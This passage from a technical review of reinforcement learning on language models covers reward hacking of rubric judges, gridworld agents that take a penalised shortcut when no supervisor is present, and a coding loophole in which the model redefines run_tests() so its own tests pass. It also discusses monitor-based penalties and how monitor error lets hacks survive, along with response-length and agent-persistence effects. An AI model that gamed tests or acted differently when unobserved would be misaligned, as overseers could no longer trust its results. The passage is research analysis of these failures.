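
where b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. Since the two parts are recorded separately, the gap between training reward and ordinary score is known at every step. The group trained Qwen3-4B once for each of four biases on two kinds of task, general instructions and health questions. The last column of the table gives scores on a separate instruction-following test for the first kind and on HealthBench for the second.

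| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Step at which hacking became clear | Odds ratio | Test score after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | none | | | 33.3 |
| | certain words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| | a three-part format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| | self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| | a warm closing phrase | not during the run | | |
| Health | none | | | 47.4 |
| | a warm closing phrase | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
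| | certain words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| | self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| | a three-part format | not during the run | | |

In the six runs with hacking, the training reward kept rising while the ordinary score levelled off or fell. Self-praise lowered scores the most, leaving the model well below its pre-RL scores of 31.7 on instructions and 42.8 on health questions.

The odds ratio covers the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A value above 1 means that the feature was more common in good replies than in poor ones. Within each kind of task, the model exploited a feature sooner if that feature tended to accompany good replies. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary learning makes such a feature more frequent even without the bonus, which gives the bonus more instances to reinforce. The pattern is plausible, but six runs are too few to settle it.

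Qwen exploited a bias in six cases and failed to in two, which were warm closings on instructions and the three-part format on health questions. It learned to use each feature in the other kind of task, so it was capable of both. The group suspects that the features were too rare in the tasks where it failed for the model to find them in time. A longer run might have ended differently, so a developer who saw no hacking by the last step could not conclude that the judge was sound.

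Once Qwen had found a bias, the easier the behaviour was to produce, the faster it spread. When the group asked for each feature directly, Qwen supplied the words, tone or self-praise at least 95% of the time, but the format only 66% of the time. In training, the easier features became at least 40 percentage points more common within 100 steps. The format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring replies, and about as long when the group changed the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0.

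CHERRL's ordinary judge is only a reference point, since it has whatever biases its underlying model has. A better judge would help with those biases, but it can't supply a criterion that the rubric leaves out. Gupta and Joshi summarise a 2026 study by Mahmoud and colleagues that separates the two problems. With a weak judge on medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that the reply did not meet grew from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong judge, it did not grow. Yet when other judges compared replies without the rubric, they still preferred the base model's reply on 78.4% of prompts.

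The strong judge applied the rubric more accurately, but the trained model still became worse in ways the rubric did not cover. The 78.4% figure is a rough measure of the damage because it depends on the preferences of the judges in the comparison. Even so, a developer who sees a model hacking a rubric should check the criteria before paying for a larger judge.

### Observed and hidden rewards in small grids

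A reward can be computed correctly and still omit part of what the designer wants. Çağatan and Zhao studied this in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), using small text grids in which an agent moves one square at a time. They trained the agent on an observed reward and measured what the designer wanted with a hidden reward that the agent never received. They used the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, none of which had shown a gap between the two rewards before RL.

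In the Absent Supervisor grid, the short route crosses a square where the agent loses points only while a supervisor is present. The hidden reward deducts those points every time. In Boat Race, the agent is supposed to complete laps of a track and earns points for crossing arrows in the right direction, but it can also earn them by stepping back and forth over one arrow.

| Grid | Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
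|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | 7B, two of three runs | about 25 | about 10 |
| | 14B, stopped early | about 40 | about 25 |
| Boat Race | 7B, three runs | about 22 | about 0 |
| | 14B, stopped early | about 22 | about 0 |

The third 7B run on Absent Supervisor stalled. The two smaller models also learned the shortcut and the back-and-forth loop, so making the model roughly nine times larger did not remove either problem. The evidence is weakest for the 14B model because its training on these two grids ended before its scores had settled.

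Boat Race shows that a model can learn to hack even when hacking earns no more reward than honest work. Going back and forth earned the smaller models an observed reward of about 22, more than anything else they tried. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model that Çağatan and Zhao tested without further training, completed laps and earned 24. The smaller models never completed laps during training, so GRPO had no honest lap to compare with the hack.

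Çağatan and Zhao tried several ways to make the models explore. On Absent Supervisor, they added a prompt to consider less obvious moves, a longer record of past moves, and a training method that scores individual steps. The prompt delayed the shortcut but didn't prevent it, and the other two changes made no difference. Rewarding the models for choosing tokens more randomly either had no effect or turned the output into nonsense.

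How much of this should count as hacking is debatable. The prompts deliberately left out the aim of each grid, so an agent had no way to know that the supervisor's rule applied when the supervisor was away. When the researchers did state the aim, telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in Boat Race, its hidden reward rose from −9 to 22 without any RL. The grids are better evidence about what RL does with an incomplete reward than about whether models knowingly break rules.

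The reward in another grid, Island Navigation, can discourage persistence. The agent loses a point for every move, and walking into the water ends the attempt. The 1.5B, 3B and 7B models learned to head for the water, apparently mistaking it for the goal, because ending the attempt quickly lost fewer points than a long, unsuccessful search. One 14B run learned to reach the goal, but the others did not do so reliably.

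### Penalties, screening and luck

*Steering RL Training*, a benchmark of ways to prevent hacking, uses a loophole that could easily occur in real coding environments. Qwen3-4B writes solutions to programming problems, and the prompt mentions that run_tests() will check them. If the reply defines its own run_tests(), that function replaces the real one. The benchmark counts a reply as a hack if it passes only its own version of the tests. The model writes a single reply and has no tools, so the task is still simpler than an agent's work.

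Before RL, Qwen hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of replies. In every run with the loophole open, it learned to exploit it within about 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, it hacked in 79% of test replies, and in another 14% it overwrote the tests even though its answer was correct. When the team closed the loophole and trained on the same problems, the hack rate stayed at about zero. With three runs in each condition and a difference this large, there is little doubt that the flaw in the grader caused the hacking.

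If the stated batch size of 256 counts individual replies, a rate of 0.09% means about one attempted hack every four steps, which is often enough for the model to learn from. GRPO then amplifies the successful hacks. The benchmark generated 16 replies per problem, and if one hack earns 1 while the other 15 replies fail and earn 0, the hack's advantage is about +3.9. A rare hack is therefore reinforced most strongly on problems the model can't yet solve. In Countdown-Code, a similar experiment with several base models, not every model found such a trick.

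The team tested two remedies that rely on a monitor to flag hacks. The penalty subtracts the full reward for a correct solution from any flagged reply, while screening leaves flagged replies out of the update. With a perfect monitor, the hacking rate was about zero under the penalty and 0.9% under screening. Hacking rose slightly under screening because the model kept overwriting the tests in correct solutions, and those replies stayed in the training data. To the team's surprise, both remedies also produced models that programmed better than those trained without the loophole.

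No real monitor is perfect, and RL can teach a model to write hacks that a monitor misses. In the benchmark, the consequences varied greatly with the seed. When the team made a perfect monitor wrong 10% of the time, the average hack rate under the penalty was 15%. Only one of the three runs had learned to hack, so its rate was about 45% if the other two were near zero. Screening failed in one of three runs when the monitor was a classifier reading the model's internal activations, and in two of three when it was a language model. Most runs ended with either almost no hacking or a rate of 40 to 60%, so a group that ran only one seed could have judged the same remedy a success or a failure.

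The team traced the failed penalty run to a penalty that was too small. A simple calculation shows when this happens. Suppose a correct solution earns 1, the penalty is also 1, and the monitor is wrong about any reply with probability e. A hack earns 1 if the monitor misses it and 0 otherwise, or e on average. If a fraction s of honest attempts are correct, honest attempts earn s − e on average, because the monitor wrongly penalises some of them. Hacking is the worse choice only if

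e < s − e, or s > 2e

With a monitor that is 90% accurate, the model must solve more than 20% of its honest attempts before the penalty makes the expected reward for hacking lower than for honest attempts. With a monitor that is 70% accurate, it must solve more than 60%. A larger penalty would lower these thresholds, but it would also punish honest solutions more heavily when the monitor wrongly flags them. In the benchmark, penalties from inaccurate monitors already slowed the model's progress in learning the coding task.

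However, models did not always learn to hack when hacking raised their expected reward. Across all the monitors, only one run with a penalty ended with a hack rate above 20%, even though correct solutions were rare and hacking must still have raised the expected reward on many problems under the weaker monitors. Whether a run learned to hack seems to have depended on whether a few early hacks got past the monitor. That risk is greatest on hard problems, where honest attempts seldom earn any reward, and Thaman's released models also hacked most on hard problems.

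## Experiments on response length

A model's answers often grow longer or shorter during RL even when the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Much of this drift comes from parts of the recipe that seem unrelated to length, such as how the loss averages over tokens or how many updates follow each batch of attempts. In experiments that change one of these parts on a fixed model, longer answers are sometimes more accurate, sometimes less accurate, and sometimes no different in accuracy.

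### The length term in GRPO

After giving every token in an attempt the same advantage, GRPO averages over the tokens of each attempt and then over the group:

J = (1/G) Σ_i (1/|o_i|) Σ_t min(ρ_i,t A_i, clip(ρ_i,t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i)

Training changes the weights to increase J (the loss is −J). G is the number of attempts in the group, |o_i| is the number of tokens in attempt i, and ρ_i,t is the new probability of token t divided by its old probability. The clip function caps each update.

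The factor 1/|o_i| divides an attempt's advantage among its tokens. In the earlier example of four attempts at a coding task, each failure had an advantage of −0.58. If a failed attempt is 200 tokens long, the update pushes down each token with a weight of 0.58/200, or about 0.0029. If it is 2,000 tokens long, the weight is about 0.00029. Each token of the longer attempt gets a tenth of the penalty, even though both attempts are equally wrong. Among correct attempts, the bias favours short ones, since an advantage of +1.73 gives each token a weight of about 0.0087 in a 200-token attempt and 0.00087 in a 2,000-token one.

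Liu and colleagues described this bias in March 2025. They also found the same division in five open-source implementations of PPO, an older RL algorithm whose formula doesn't include it. They suspect the division came from pretraining code, where it is harmless because every sequence has the same length. Groups that used PPO instead of GRPO may therefore have had the same bias without knowing it.

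Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, tested how much of the growth in response length depends on training with wrong answers. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Under GRPO, wrong answers on the test set became shorter at first and then much longer, while correct ones grew only slightly. When the group trained the model to imitate only its own correct answers, both kinds stayed about the same length. But this version solved 53.6% of the puzzles, compared with 71.4% for GRPO, so leaving out wrong answers to control length can lower accuracy considerably. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the gap was only about 3 points.

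### Corrections to the loss

Liu and colleagues' correction, Dr. GRPO, replaces |o_i| with a constant, such as the token limit, and also drops the division by the standard deviation. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, divides by the total number of tokens in the group. Suppose the four attempts are 800, 200, 1,000 and 2,000 tokens long, and the first is correct. DAPO's divisor is then 4,000, which is the same as dividing by the four attempts and then by their mean length of 1,000. Leaving out the division by four, which all three methods share, the weights per token are:

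| Attempt | Tokens | GRPO | DAPO | Dr. GRPO, with a constant of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 800 | +0.0022 | +0.0017 | +0.00075 |
| Wrong | 200 | −0.0029 | −0.00058 | −0.00025 |
| Wrong | 1,000 | −0.00058 | −0.00058 | −0.00025 |
| Wrong | 2,000 | −0.00029 | −0.00058 | −0.00025 |

With either correction, every token of every wrong answer in the group gets the same penalty, so a long wrong answer gets a larger total penalty than a short one.

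Liu and colleagues compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO on the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model. Answers grew longer under both methods while the reward was rising. When the reward began to level off, answers kept lengthening under GRPO, but Dr. GRPO limited the growth. On five mathematics benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's, and its accuracy was similar. The group published these lengths as curves, without token counts. It also used Dr. GRPO to raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy from 38.2% to 51.4%, but without a matching GRPO run for comparison.

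Samineni and colleagues attribute the length bias to the combination of giving every token equal advantage and dividing by length. Dr. GRPO keeps the equal advantage but removes the division by length, and its wrong answers are shorter, which suggests that the division causes most of the bias. However, Dr. GRPO also removes the normalization by standard deviation, which may partly explain the shorter answers.

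*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) has the best comparison for DAPO. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, training was stable with either GRPO's averaging or DAPO's. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, GRPO's averaging left wrong answers much longer than correct ones and made training unstable. The researchers attribute this difference to how much the lengths of answers to the same problem vary. The standard deviation of those lengths was 1.10 times the mean for the Qwen model and 0.45 times for the distilled one. The same flaw in the loss can therefore do more harm from one starting checkpoint than from another.

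DAPO's averaging removes a bias but doesn't keep answers short. When Nohara and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base using this averaging without a length penalty, the model scored 19.5% on AIME 2024 and used more than 12,000 tokens per answer on average.

Batch size can determine whether answers grow or shrink. When Nohara and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base by generating answers to 512 problems at a time and making 16 updates from them, the answers became shorter and test scores fell. When they generated answers to 64 problems at a time and made a single update, the answers grew longer and scores held steady. A likely reason is that, after several updates, the model differed too much from the version that had generated the answers.

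### The length-unbiased variant of GSPO

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) replaces GRPO's ratio for each token with a single ratio for the whole answer:

s_i = (new probability of answer i / old probability of answer i)^(1/|o_i|)

The exponent brings back the division by length. GSPO also clips whole answers, so an answer whose ratio has moved too far can be excluded from the update. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* that, with common settings, this removes more wrong answers than correct ones. The bias towards short correct answers then outweighs the bias towards long wrong ones, and the model's answers get shorter and shorter.

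Their correction, LUSPO, multiplies each answer's term by its length, which cancels the effect of the exponent. They trained two models with each loss for the same number of steps:

| Starting model | Loss | Average tokens | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | no RL | not reported | 1.6% | 3.6% |
| | GSPO | 2,611 | 11.8% | 11.2% |
| | LUSPO | 3,940 | 14.7% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | no RL | not reported | 60.0% | 57.2% |
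| | GSPO | 6,757 | 76.7% | 59.2% |
| | LUSPO | 11,014 | 83.6% | 76.3% |

LUSPO's answers were 51% longer on the first model and 63% longer on the second. Dr. GRPO's correction for length made answers shorter. The two results are compatible because the length bias favours both short correct answers and long wrong ones, so removing it can lengthen or shorten answers, depending on which effect was stronger.

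The higher scores, especially the 17-point gap on AIME 2025, suggest that the extra tokens were useful. However, both runs had the same number of steps, and a step with longer answers takes more compute. LUSPO's advantage might be smaller if both runs used the same amount of compute.

### Growing length and growing reasoning

In early 2025, many researchers took the steady growth of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers during RL as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work and correct it. Liu and colleagues questioned this, noting that some of the growth could come from the length term and that R1-Zero's base model wrote phrases such as "wait" and "Aha!" before any RL. R1-Zero wrote them more often, but on nearly half of the questions they examined, its answers with such self-reflection were no more accurate than those without it.

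Samineni and colleagues go further, calling GRPO's credit assignment the primary cause of longer answers. This seems too strong for R1-Zero. Liu and colleagues measured answers to 500 mathematics questions and found that the average correct answer grew from 621 characters in the base model to 4,965 in R1-Zero, and the average wrong answer from 1,039 to 8,206. Both became about eight times as long, even though GRPO's length term favours shorter answers when they are correct. R1-Zero also solved harder questions, which may need longer solutions, and habits from its wrong answers may have carried over to its correct ones. The length term therefore doesn't explain all of the growth, though the early-2025 reading was still too simple.

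Liu, Yin and colleagues partly defend the older view, arguing that longer answers give a model more room to explore. Their results on AIME are consistent with this, but their results on questions about images are less so. GRPO lengthened the answers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct and GSPO shortened them sharply, yet the two versions averaged 44.0% and 43.6% on six benchmarks. When the group added harder mathematics problems to the training data, the answers grew longer under GSPO too, but the average was again 43.6%.

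Length can also increase with no gain in reward. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes RL on a trillion-parameter model, compares two rules for reply format. Under the looser rule, length rose rapidly while the reward stayed flat, because the model exploited the loose format. The developers used the stricter rule, which required the reply to end immediately after the answer, for the whole run. Even then, the paper reports, answers kept getting longer without explicit control of length, regardless of problem difficulty.

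### Penalties, targets and token limits

A developer can also put length in the reward. One of the penalties that Nohara and colleagues tested, ALP, is stronger on problems the model usually solves:

reward = c − β × length × max(p, 1/G)

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, p is the share of correct answers to that problem, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.00002 and G is 16, a 5,000-token answer loses 0.1 on a problem the model always solves and about 0.006 on one it solves once in 16 tries.

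The value of β matters less when every answer in a group is correct, because dividing by the standard deviation then cancels it. In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use such groups by adding a reward for relatively short answers, and report more concise reasoning with no loss of overall accuracy.

With a length target, an answer can also lose reward for being too short. L1, a 2025 method by Aggarwal and Welleck, puts the desired length in the prompt and deducts reward if the answer is longer or shorter. A simple version of the reward is c − α × |target − length|, where c is 1 for a correct answer. If α is 0.0003 and the target is 1,000 tokens, correct answers of 500 and 1,500 tokens both earn 0.85.

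Length rewards don't always have the intended effect. In *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), a reward for short answers at first made Qwen3-4B more concise without reducing its accuracy. Later in training, its answers grew longer again, mainly because the wrong answers lengthened. A reward for long answers produced longer reasoning, but the later increases in length coincided with more repetition.

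Penalties can also shorten answers too far. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) tested GRPO with a fixed bonus for short correct answers and different penalties for long wrong ones. Larger penalties generally shortened answers faster, though the point of training collapse varied erratically. Removing the penalty on wrong answers helped, but one run without it still collapsed with a different initialisation.

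Training only on short answers can also backfire. Nohara and colleagues tried GFPO, a method that generates 16 answers and learns from the eight shortest. They could not reproduce its published reduction in length, and answers grew longer than with DAPO's loss alone, probably because the discarded answers included the long failures that training should have discouraged.

A token limit shortens answers without any penalty in the reward. An answer that the harness cuts off has no final result to check, so it earns nothing. Mu and colleagues trained two distilled models from DeepSeek with a limit of 8,192 tokens and then tested them on AIME 2024 with two different limits:

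| Model | Test limit | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 32,768 tokens | 28.8% | 36.4% |
| | 8,192 tokens | 19.2% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 32,768 tokens | 55.3% | 54.4% |
| | 8,192 tokens | 39.3% | 51.7% |

RL did not improve the 7B model's score under the generous token limit but raised it by 12 points under the tighter one, so it seems mainly to have taught the model to finish sooner. DeepScaleR began training with the same tighter limit before raising it to 16,384 and then 24,576 tokens, which may help explain why its answers ended up 40% shorter than its starting checkpoint's.

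### Where shortening begins to cost accuracy

Nohara and colleagues looked for the best response length by training many versions of the same models with penalties of different strengths. They tried three methods of shortening answers on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B. With each method, accuracy on four mathematics sets rose with length, peaked, and then levelled off or fell. The pattern was similar on two sets of programming problems. It also held when they gave every version the same computing time and when they doubled the test limit to 64,000 tokens, so neither less training nor cut-off answers explain it.

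The best length depended on the test as well as the model. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the best version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens, while the version without a penalty scored 19.5% with over 12,000. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, which were harder for these models, accuracy rose with length across the whole range, from 13.3% to 21.5%, so the penalty that helped on AIME 2024 lowered accuracy here. Qwen3-1.7B also did best on AIME 2025 with its longest answers. On the other three sets, its version without a penalty matched or slightly beat the best ALP version.

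As is usual with such comparisons, random variation in training makes these results uncertain. One run with a strong penalty failed, and the group reported a second attempt with the same settings. The exact peak of 6,600 tokens is much less certain than the general pattern.

A model that gives longer answers can be less accurate on average even when its most common answer is correct for more problems. Suppose a model with short answers solves problem A in 90% of tries and problem B in 10%. Its average accuracy is 50%, and its most common answer is correct only for A. A version with longer answers solves A in 55% of tries and B in 40%, with its wrong answers to B scattered over many values. Its average accuracy is 47.5%, but its most common answer is correct for both problems.

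Nohara and colleagues found this kind of change in most of their tests. The share of problems on which the most common answer was correct kept rising with length after average accuracy had stopped improving. This supports the view that extra reasoning is useful, particularly for someone who can generate many answers and use the most common one. A user who asks only once may be better off with shorter reasoning.

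### Training prompts

The instructions in the training prompt can affect length too. In *Prior Prompt Engineering for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Taveekitworachai, Manakul and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B five times on the same mathematics problems. The prompt told the model to begin with reasoning in one run, and with a plan, code, relevant knowledge or examples in the others. They report average length over four tests, giving each test equal weight. Because the tests range from 30 to 500 problems, the table also gives the average with each problem weighted equally, calculated from their results.

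| Training prompt | Tokens, average of four tests | Tokens, average per problem | Accuracy, average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | 1,036 | 840 | 40.6% |
| Reasoning | 1,039 | 674 | 47.0% |
| Plan | 962 | 660 | 45.6% |
| Code | 919 | 693 | 46.6% |
| Knowledge | 1,078 | 715 | 44.0% |
| Examples | 774 | 658 | 47.6% |

By the published average, the model trained to start with examples was the most concise and the most accurate, and used 25% fewer tokens than the one trained to start with reasoning. Most of that gap comes from the 30 problems of AIME 2024, where the two averaged 1,136 and 2,043 tokens respectively. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, the model trained to start with examples used more tokens (686 compared with 612). Averaged per problem, the two differ by only 2%, and all five trained models are more concise than the untrained one.

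The prompts had a clearer effect on style. The model trained to plan wrote more plans, and the one trained to recall knowledge recalled more of it. The examples prompt was an exception. The model trained with it gave fewer examples than any other and reasoned much like the model trained with the standard prompt. These differences may come partly from the reward, because half of it depended on using the format each prompt described.

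### The collapse to nine tokens

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to predict which of two research ideas would do better on a benchmark. A correct prediction earned 3 points and a wrong one lost 3. The model also gained half a point for marking its reasoning with tags and half a point for labelling its answer, and lost half a point for each one it failed to do. A correct reply in the right format therefore earned 4 points, even if the tags contained no useful reasoning.

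As training approached 24,000 steps, the replies suddenly became very long and the reward fell sharply. The length then dropped to nine tokens and stayed there, while the reward recovered to about its previous level. The model had learned to give its prediction and the required formatting without any reasoning.

GRPO's length term can't explain this collapse, because the group used DAPO's loss. The 3,600-token limit may have contributed. A reply that reaches the limit before giving a prediction earns no prediction credit, so very short replies would have been the safest choice after the sudden growth.

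Mule and colleagues call this a clear case of reward hacking, but it did little harm to the predictions. The model from this run chose the better idea in 72.7% of test pairs, counting a pair only if the model made the same choice when the ideas appeared in the opposite order. A version that kept its reasoning scored 71.4%. The model from this run no longer gave the explanation that the group wanted but the reward did not require. A user who needed only the prediction would have been better off with the nine-token reply.

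When the group penalised replies under 600 characters and strengthened the term that holds the model close to its starting point, the model repeated three or four sentences before answering. SFT on a small set of reasoning examples before RL worked better. From that checkpoint, training with DAPO's loss produced coherent reasoning, while Dr. GRPO's loss reduced the reasoning to superficial remarks. For example, the model preferred an idea because it was more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates. Both trained models scored 71.4% overall.

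*Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar collapse with plain GRPO, in which answers to questions about sound shrank to almost no tokens. With the paper's own reward, but without its length penalty, answers grew longer until training became unstable.

On some tasks, skipping the work hurts performance far more. When Taveekitworachai and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen2.5-3B to begin with a plan, it learned to produce correctly formatted replies with no attempt at a solution. It still earned the half of the reward that depended on format, but it scored zero on all three mathematics tests. Qwen3-8B could choose between two research ideas without writing out its reasoning, but a mathematics problem has too many possible answers for a model to do well by guessing.

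## Experiments on how long agents keep working

At every turn, an agent either uses another tool or gives its answer. RL changes that choice even when the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, both the turn limit during training and the examples agents had imitated before RL affected how soon they stopped. The way the algorithm divided credit among the steps of a run probably mattered too, though the evidence is weaker. Working longer raised accuracy in some cases, but agents that had learned to make many tool calls could do very badly when a test allowed only a few.

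### The value of one more search

A tight limit on run length favours early answers, much as a token limit favours short ones. Suppose an agent has made five searches and would answer correctly 40% of the time now, or 70% of the time after a few more searches. A correct answer earns 1, and a wrong answer or a run that reaches the limit without an answer earns 0. Answering now therefore earns 0.4 on average. If the limit is generous and ends only one in ten of the longer runs before they answer, continuing earns 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. If the limit is tight and ends half of them, continuing earns 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, so answering at once is better.

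The same reward also does not penalize wasted searches. Once the agent has the evidence it needs, it can search three more times and still receive a reward of 1, as long as it stays within the limit.

### Tight and generous limits

To test the effect of the tool-call limit, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *ASTER*, trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 to solve mathematics problems with a Python tool. Two RL runs began from the same SFT checkpoint and differed only in this limit, which was 10 calls per attempt in one run and 50 in the other. They then tested both models with budgets from 2 to 256 calls.

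| Calls allowed in the test | Trained with up to 10 calls | Trained with up to 50 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51.5% | 32.3% |
| 256 | 77.7% | 83.0% |

The model trained with the generous limit scored higher when it had plenty of calls but lower at small budgets. Its 32.3% with two calls is well below what the same Qwen model scored without tools before any of this training, which was between 43.6% and 76.7% on the group's four benchmarks. The trained model probably used its two calls as if many more were available, and then failed to finish the problem. The group reports only one curve for each training limit, so the 5-point gap at 256 calls is less certain than the 19-point gap at two.

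Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking vs. Doing*, found a similar effect in agents that carry out tasks on websites. They trained Google's Gemma 3 12B with a simple form of RL that keeps only the successful runs and trains the model to imitate them. Under a five-step limit in training, the agent can never complete a task that takes eight steps, so the runs it learns to imitate are never that long. The resulting agent often stopped too early in tests that allowed 30 steps.

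A high step limit from the start caused a different problem, because the model also learned to imitate the detours that successful long runs often contained, such as clicking on random links and going back. Shen and colleagues therefore tried starting with a limit of 10 steps and raising it to 30 during training. The table shows success rates on two sets of web tasks.

| Limit during training | WebVoyager | WebArena |
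|---|---|---|
| No RL | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| 10 steps | 59.1% | 23.8% |
| 30 steps | 45.2% | 19.0% |
| 10 steps, rising to 30 | 64.8% | 26.1% |

With a fixed limit of 10 steps, the agent took fewer steps as training went on. With a fixed limit of 30, its runs quickly became longer and less purposeful. With a rising limit, its runs first became shorter and then longer. As the number of steps grew, the agent also wrote less reasoning at each step.

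The extra persistence did not help on every site. On Amazon tasks, the agent trained with the rising limit succeeded 48.3% of the time, compared with 74.1% for the agent trained with a 10-step limit, and the gap on GitHub was about as large. The rising-limit agent sometimes left a site to search on Bing instead of using the site's own filters. Each site has only about 33 tasks, so each gap is roughly eight tasks.

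### Examples imitated before RL

The SFT stage can determine whether an agent keeps using its tools. Zhang and colleagues ran RL on the same Qwen model without SFT and after SFT on three different datasets. Without SFT, the model wrote long reasoning and rarely used Python. They then tried a reward that required both a correct answer and at least one tool call. Tool use rose at first, but the model often went back to solving the problem in text and running a brief check at the end, which was enough to meet the tool-call requirement.

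Most examples in two of the SFT datasets contained only one or two tool calls. After SFT on one of them, tool use rose and then fell back during RL. After SFT on the other, tool use reached about four calls per problem. The third dataset, which the group built itself, contained many more long examples, and the model trained on it used the tool heavily throughout RL.

The group also divided its own 45,000 examples by the number of calls and repeated the training on each subset. The 4,000 examples with at least nine calls led to higher accuracy on AIME 2025 than the 37,000 with at most five or the 22,000 with at most one. During RL, the number of calls stayed close to the pattern in the SFT data. A difference in persistence between two released agents could therefore come from SFT, even if both developers emphasise their RL.

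It is less clear that length is why the long examples raised accuracy. Problems that take nine calls may also be harder, and practice on hard problems could have helped. Zhang and colleagues compared the difficulty of their full dataset with that of one other dataset, but did not report such a comparison for the parts of their dataset.

The benefit also appeared only after RL. In the group's full recipe, SFT on the long examples lowered the model's AIME 2025 score from 72.7% to 54.6%, and RL then raised it to 85.0%. A developer who chose SFT data by the model's score right after SFT could easily have rejected these examples.

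### Credit for each search

Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, trained search agents from Qwen3-8B with four ways of assigning credit. All four used the same software and the same 9,000 questions:

- **Search-R1** uses ordinary GRPO with a reward for the final answer only.
- **Tree-GRPO** starts several branches from the same partial run and compares their results.
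- **GiGPO** also compares steps that different runs took from similar situations, and gives a step less credit the further it is from the end of the run.
- **IGPO** adds a reward for each search, based on how much the results raise the model's probability of giving the correct answer.

GiGPO's discount favours short runs. With a hypothetical discount factor of 0.9 per step, a search two steps before a correct answer gets a credit of 0.81, while one five steps before it gets 0.59. IGPO might favour longer runs, because a search can earn credit even if the final answer is wrong.

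The table shows the average number of searches and the share of exactly correct answers. The training and test limits were the same in each case.

| Method | Searches, 4-turn limit | Accuracy, 4-turn limit | Searches, 32-turn limit | Accuracy, 32-turn limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 1.7 | 49.5% | 5.4 | 43.3% |
| GiGPO | 1.6 | 47.2% | 1.4 | 42.3% |
| IGPO | 3.0 | 49.1% | 2.2 | 44.9% |
| Tree-GRPO | 2.1 | 44.6% | 2.5 | 44.3% |

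These search counts come from the paper's detailed results and conflict with its main text. According to the text, Search-R1 and IGPO averaged about eight searches under the 32-turn limit, and GiGPO and Tree-GRPO about four. The detailed results cover every combination of training and test limits, and the average never exceeds 5.4 searches, so the figures in the text are probably wrong.

With the higher limit, accuracy fell by 4 to 6 points for three of the methods and hardly changed for Tree-GRPO. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drops to unstable training on long runs. They also note that almost all of these questions can be answered within eight searches, so a 32-turn limit could help little. It might help more on harder questions.

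The IGPO agent was trained with a limit of four turns and averaged 3.00 searches when tested with the same limit. No agent tested with four turns averaged more than three searches, probably because agents needed the last turn for the answer. When the test allowed 32 turns, the IGPO agent still averaged 3.00 searches, so it had apparently learned to search three times and then answer, almost regardless of the question.

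A habit of searching more can lower accuracy when turns are tightly limited. In *ASTER*, the Search-R1 agent trained with a limit of eight turns averaged four searches and answered 44.3% of questions correctly. When the test allowed only four turns, its accuracy fell to 21.0%.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the differences in search counts to how each method assigns credit. This is plausible for GiGPO, whose agent made few searches under every limit, but less convincing for IGPO. When they doubled the number of questions per training batch from 32 to 64, IGPO's average fell from 3.0 searches to 1.5, slightly below GiGPO's original figure. Training on an older copy of Wikipedia, which lacked evidence for 3,321 of the 9,000 questions, also lowered the average, to 1.7. In addition, IGPO's formula subtracts the average gain of the searches in a group, so a search that adds little can lower a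 run's credit instead of raising it.

Chance may play a large part too. Search-R1 averaged 1.7, 4.0, 2.5 and 5.4 searches when trained with limits of 4, 8, 16 and 32 turns, respectively. The limit alone is unlikely to produce such an uneven pattern. The learning rate also varied between methods, because the group adjusted it to prevent training from collapsing.

The number of searches an agent makes also depends on how good its queries are. On 2,000 further questions, the group compared each agent's queries with those the untrained model would have written at the same point. GiGPO's queries found 49.6% of the supporting documents, compared with 40.0% for the untrained model's. About 40% of the documents that IGPO's searches returned had already appeared in the same run, compared with 4% for Search-R1. GiGPO's agent may have needed fewer searches because its queries were better, while IGPO's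 agent kept searching partly by repeating itself.

### Rewards for finding evidence

Some search agents return documents instead of an answer, so their reward can depend on those documents. Tsymboi and colleagues trained such an agent, T-Search, from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In early experiments, they based the reward on precision, the share of returned documents that are relevant, or on F1, which combines precision with recall. The agent began to search less, return only a few documents and finish before it had all the evidence.

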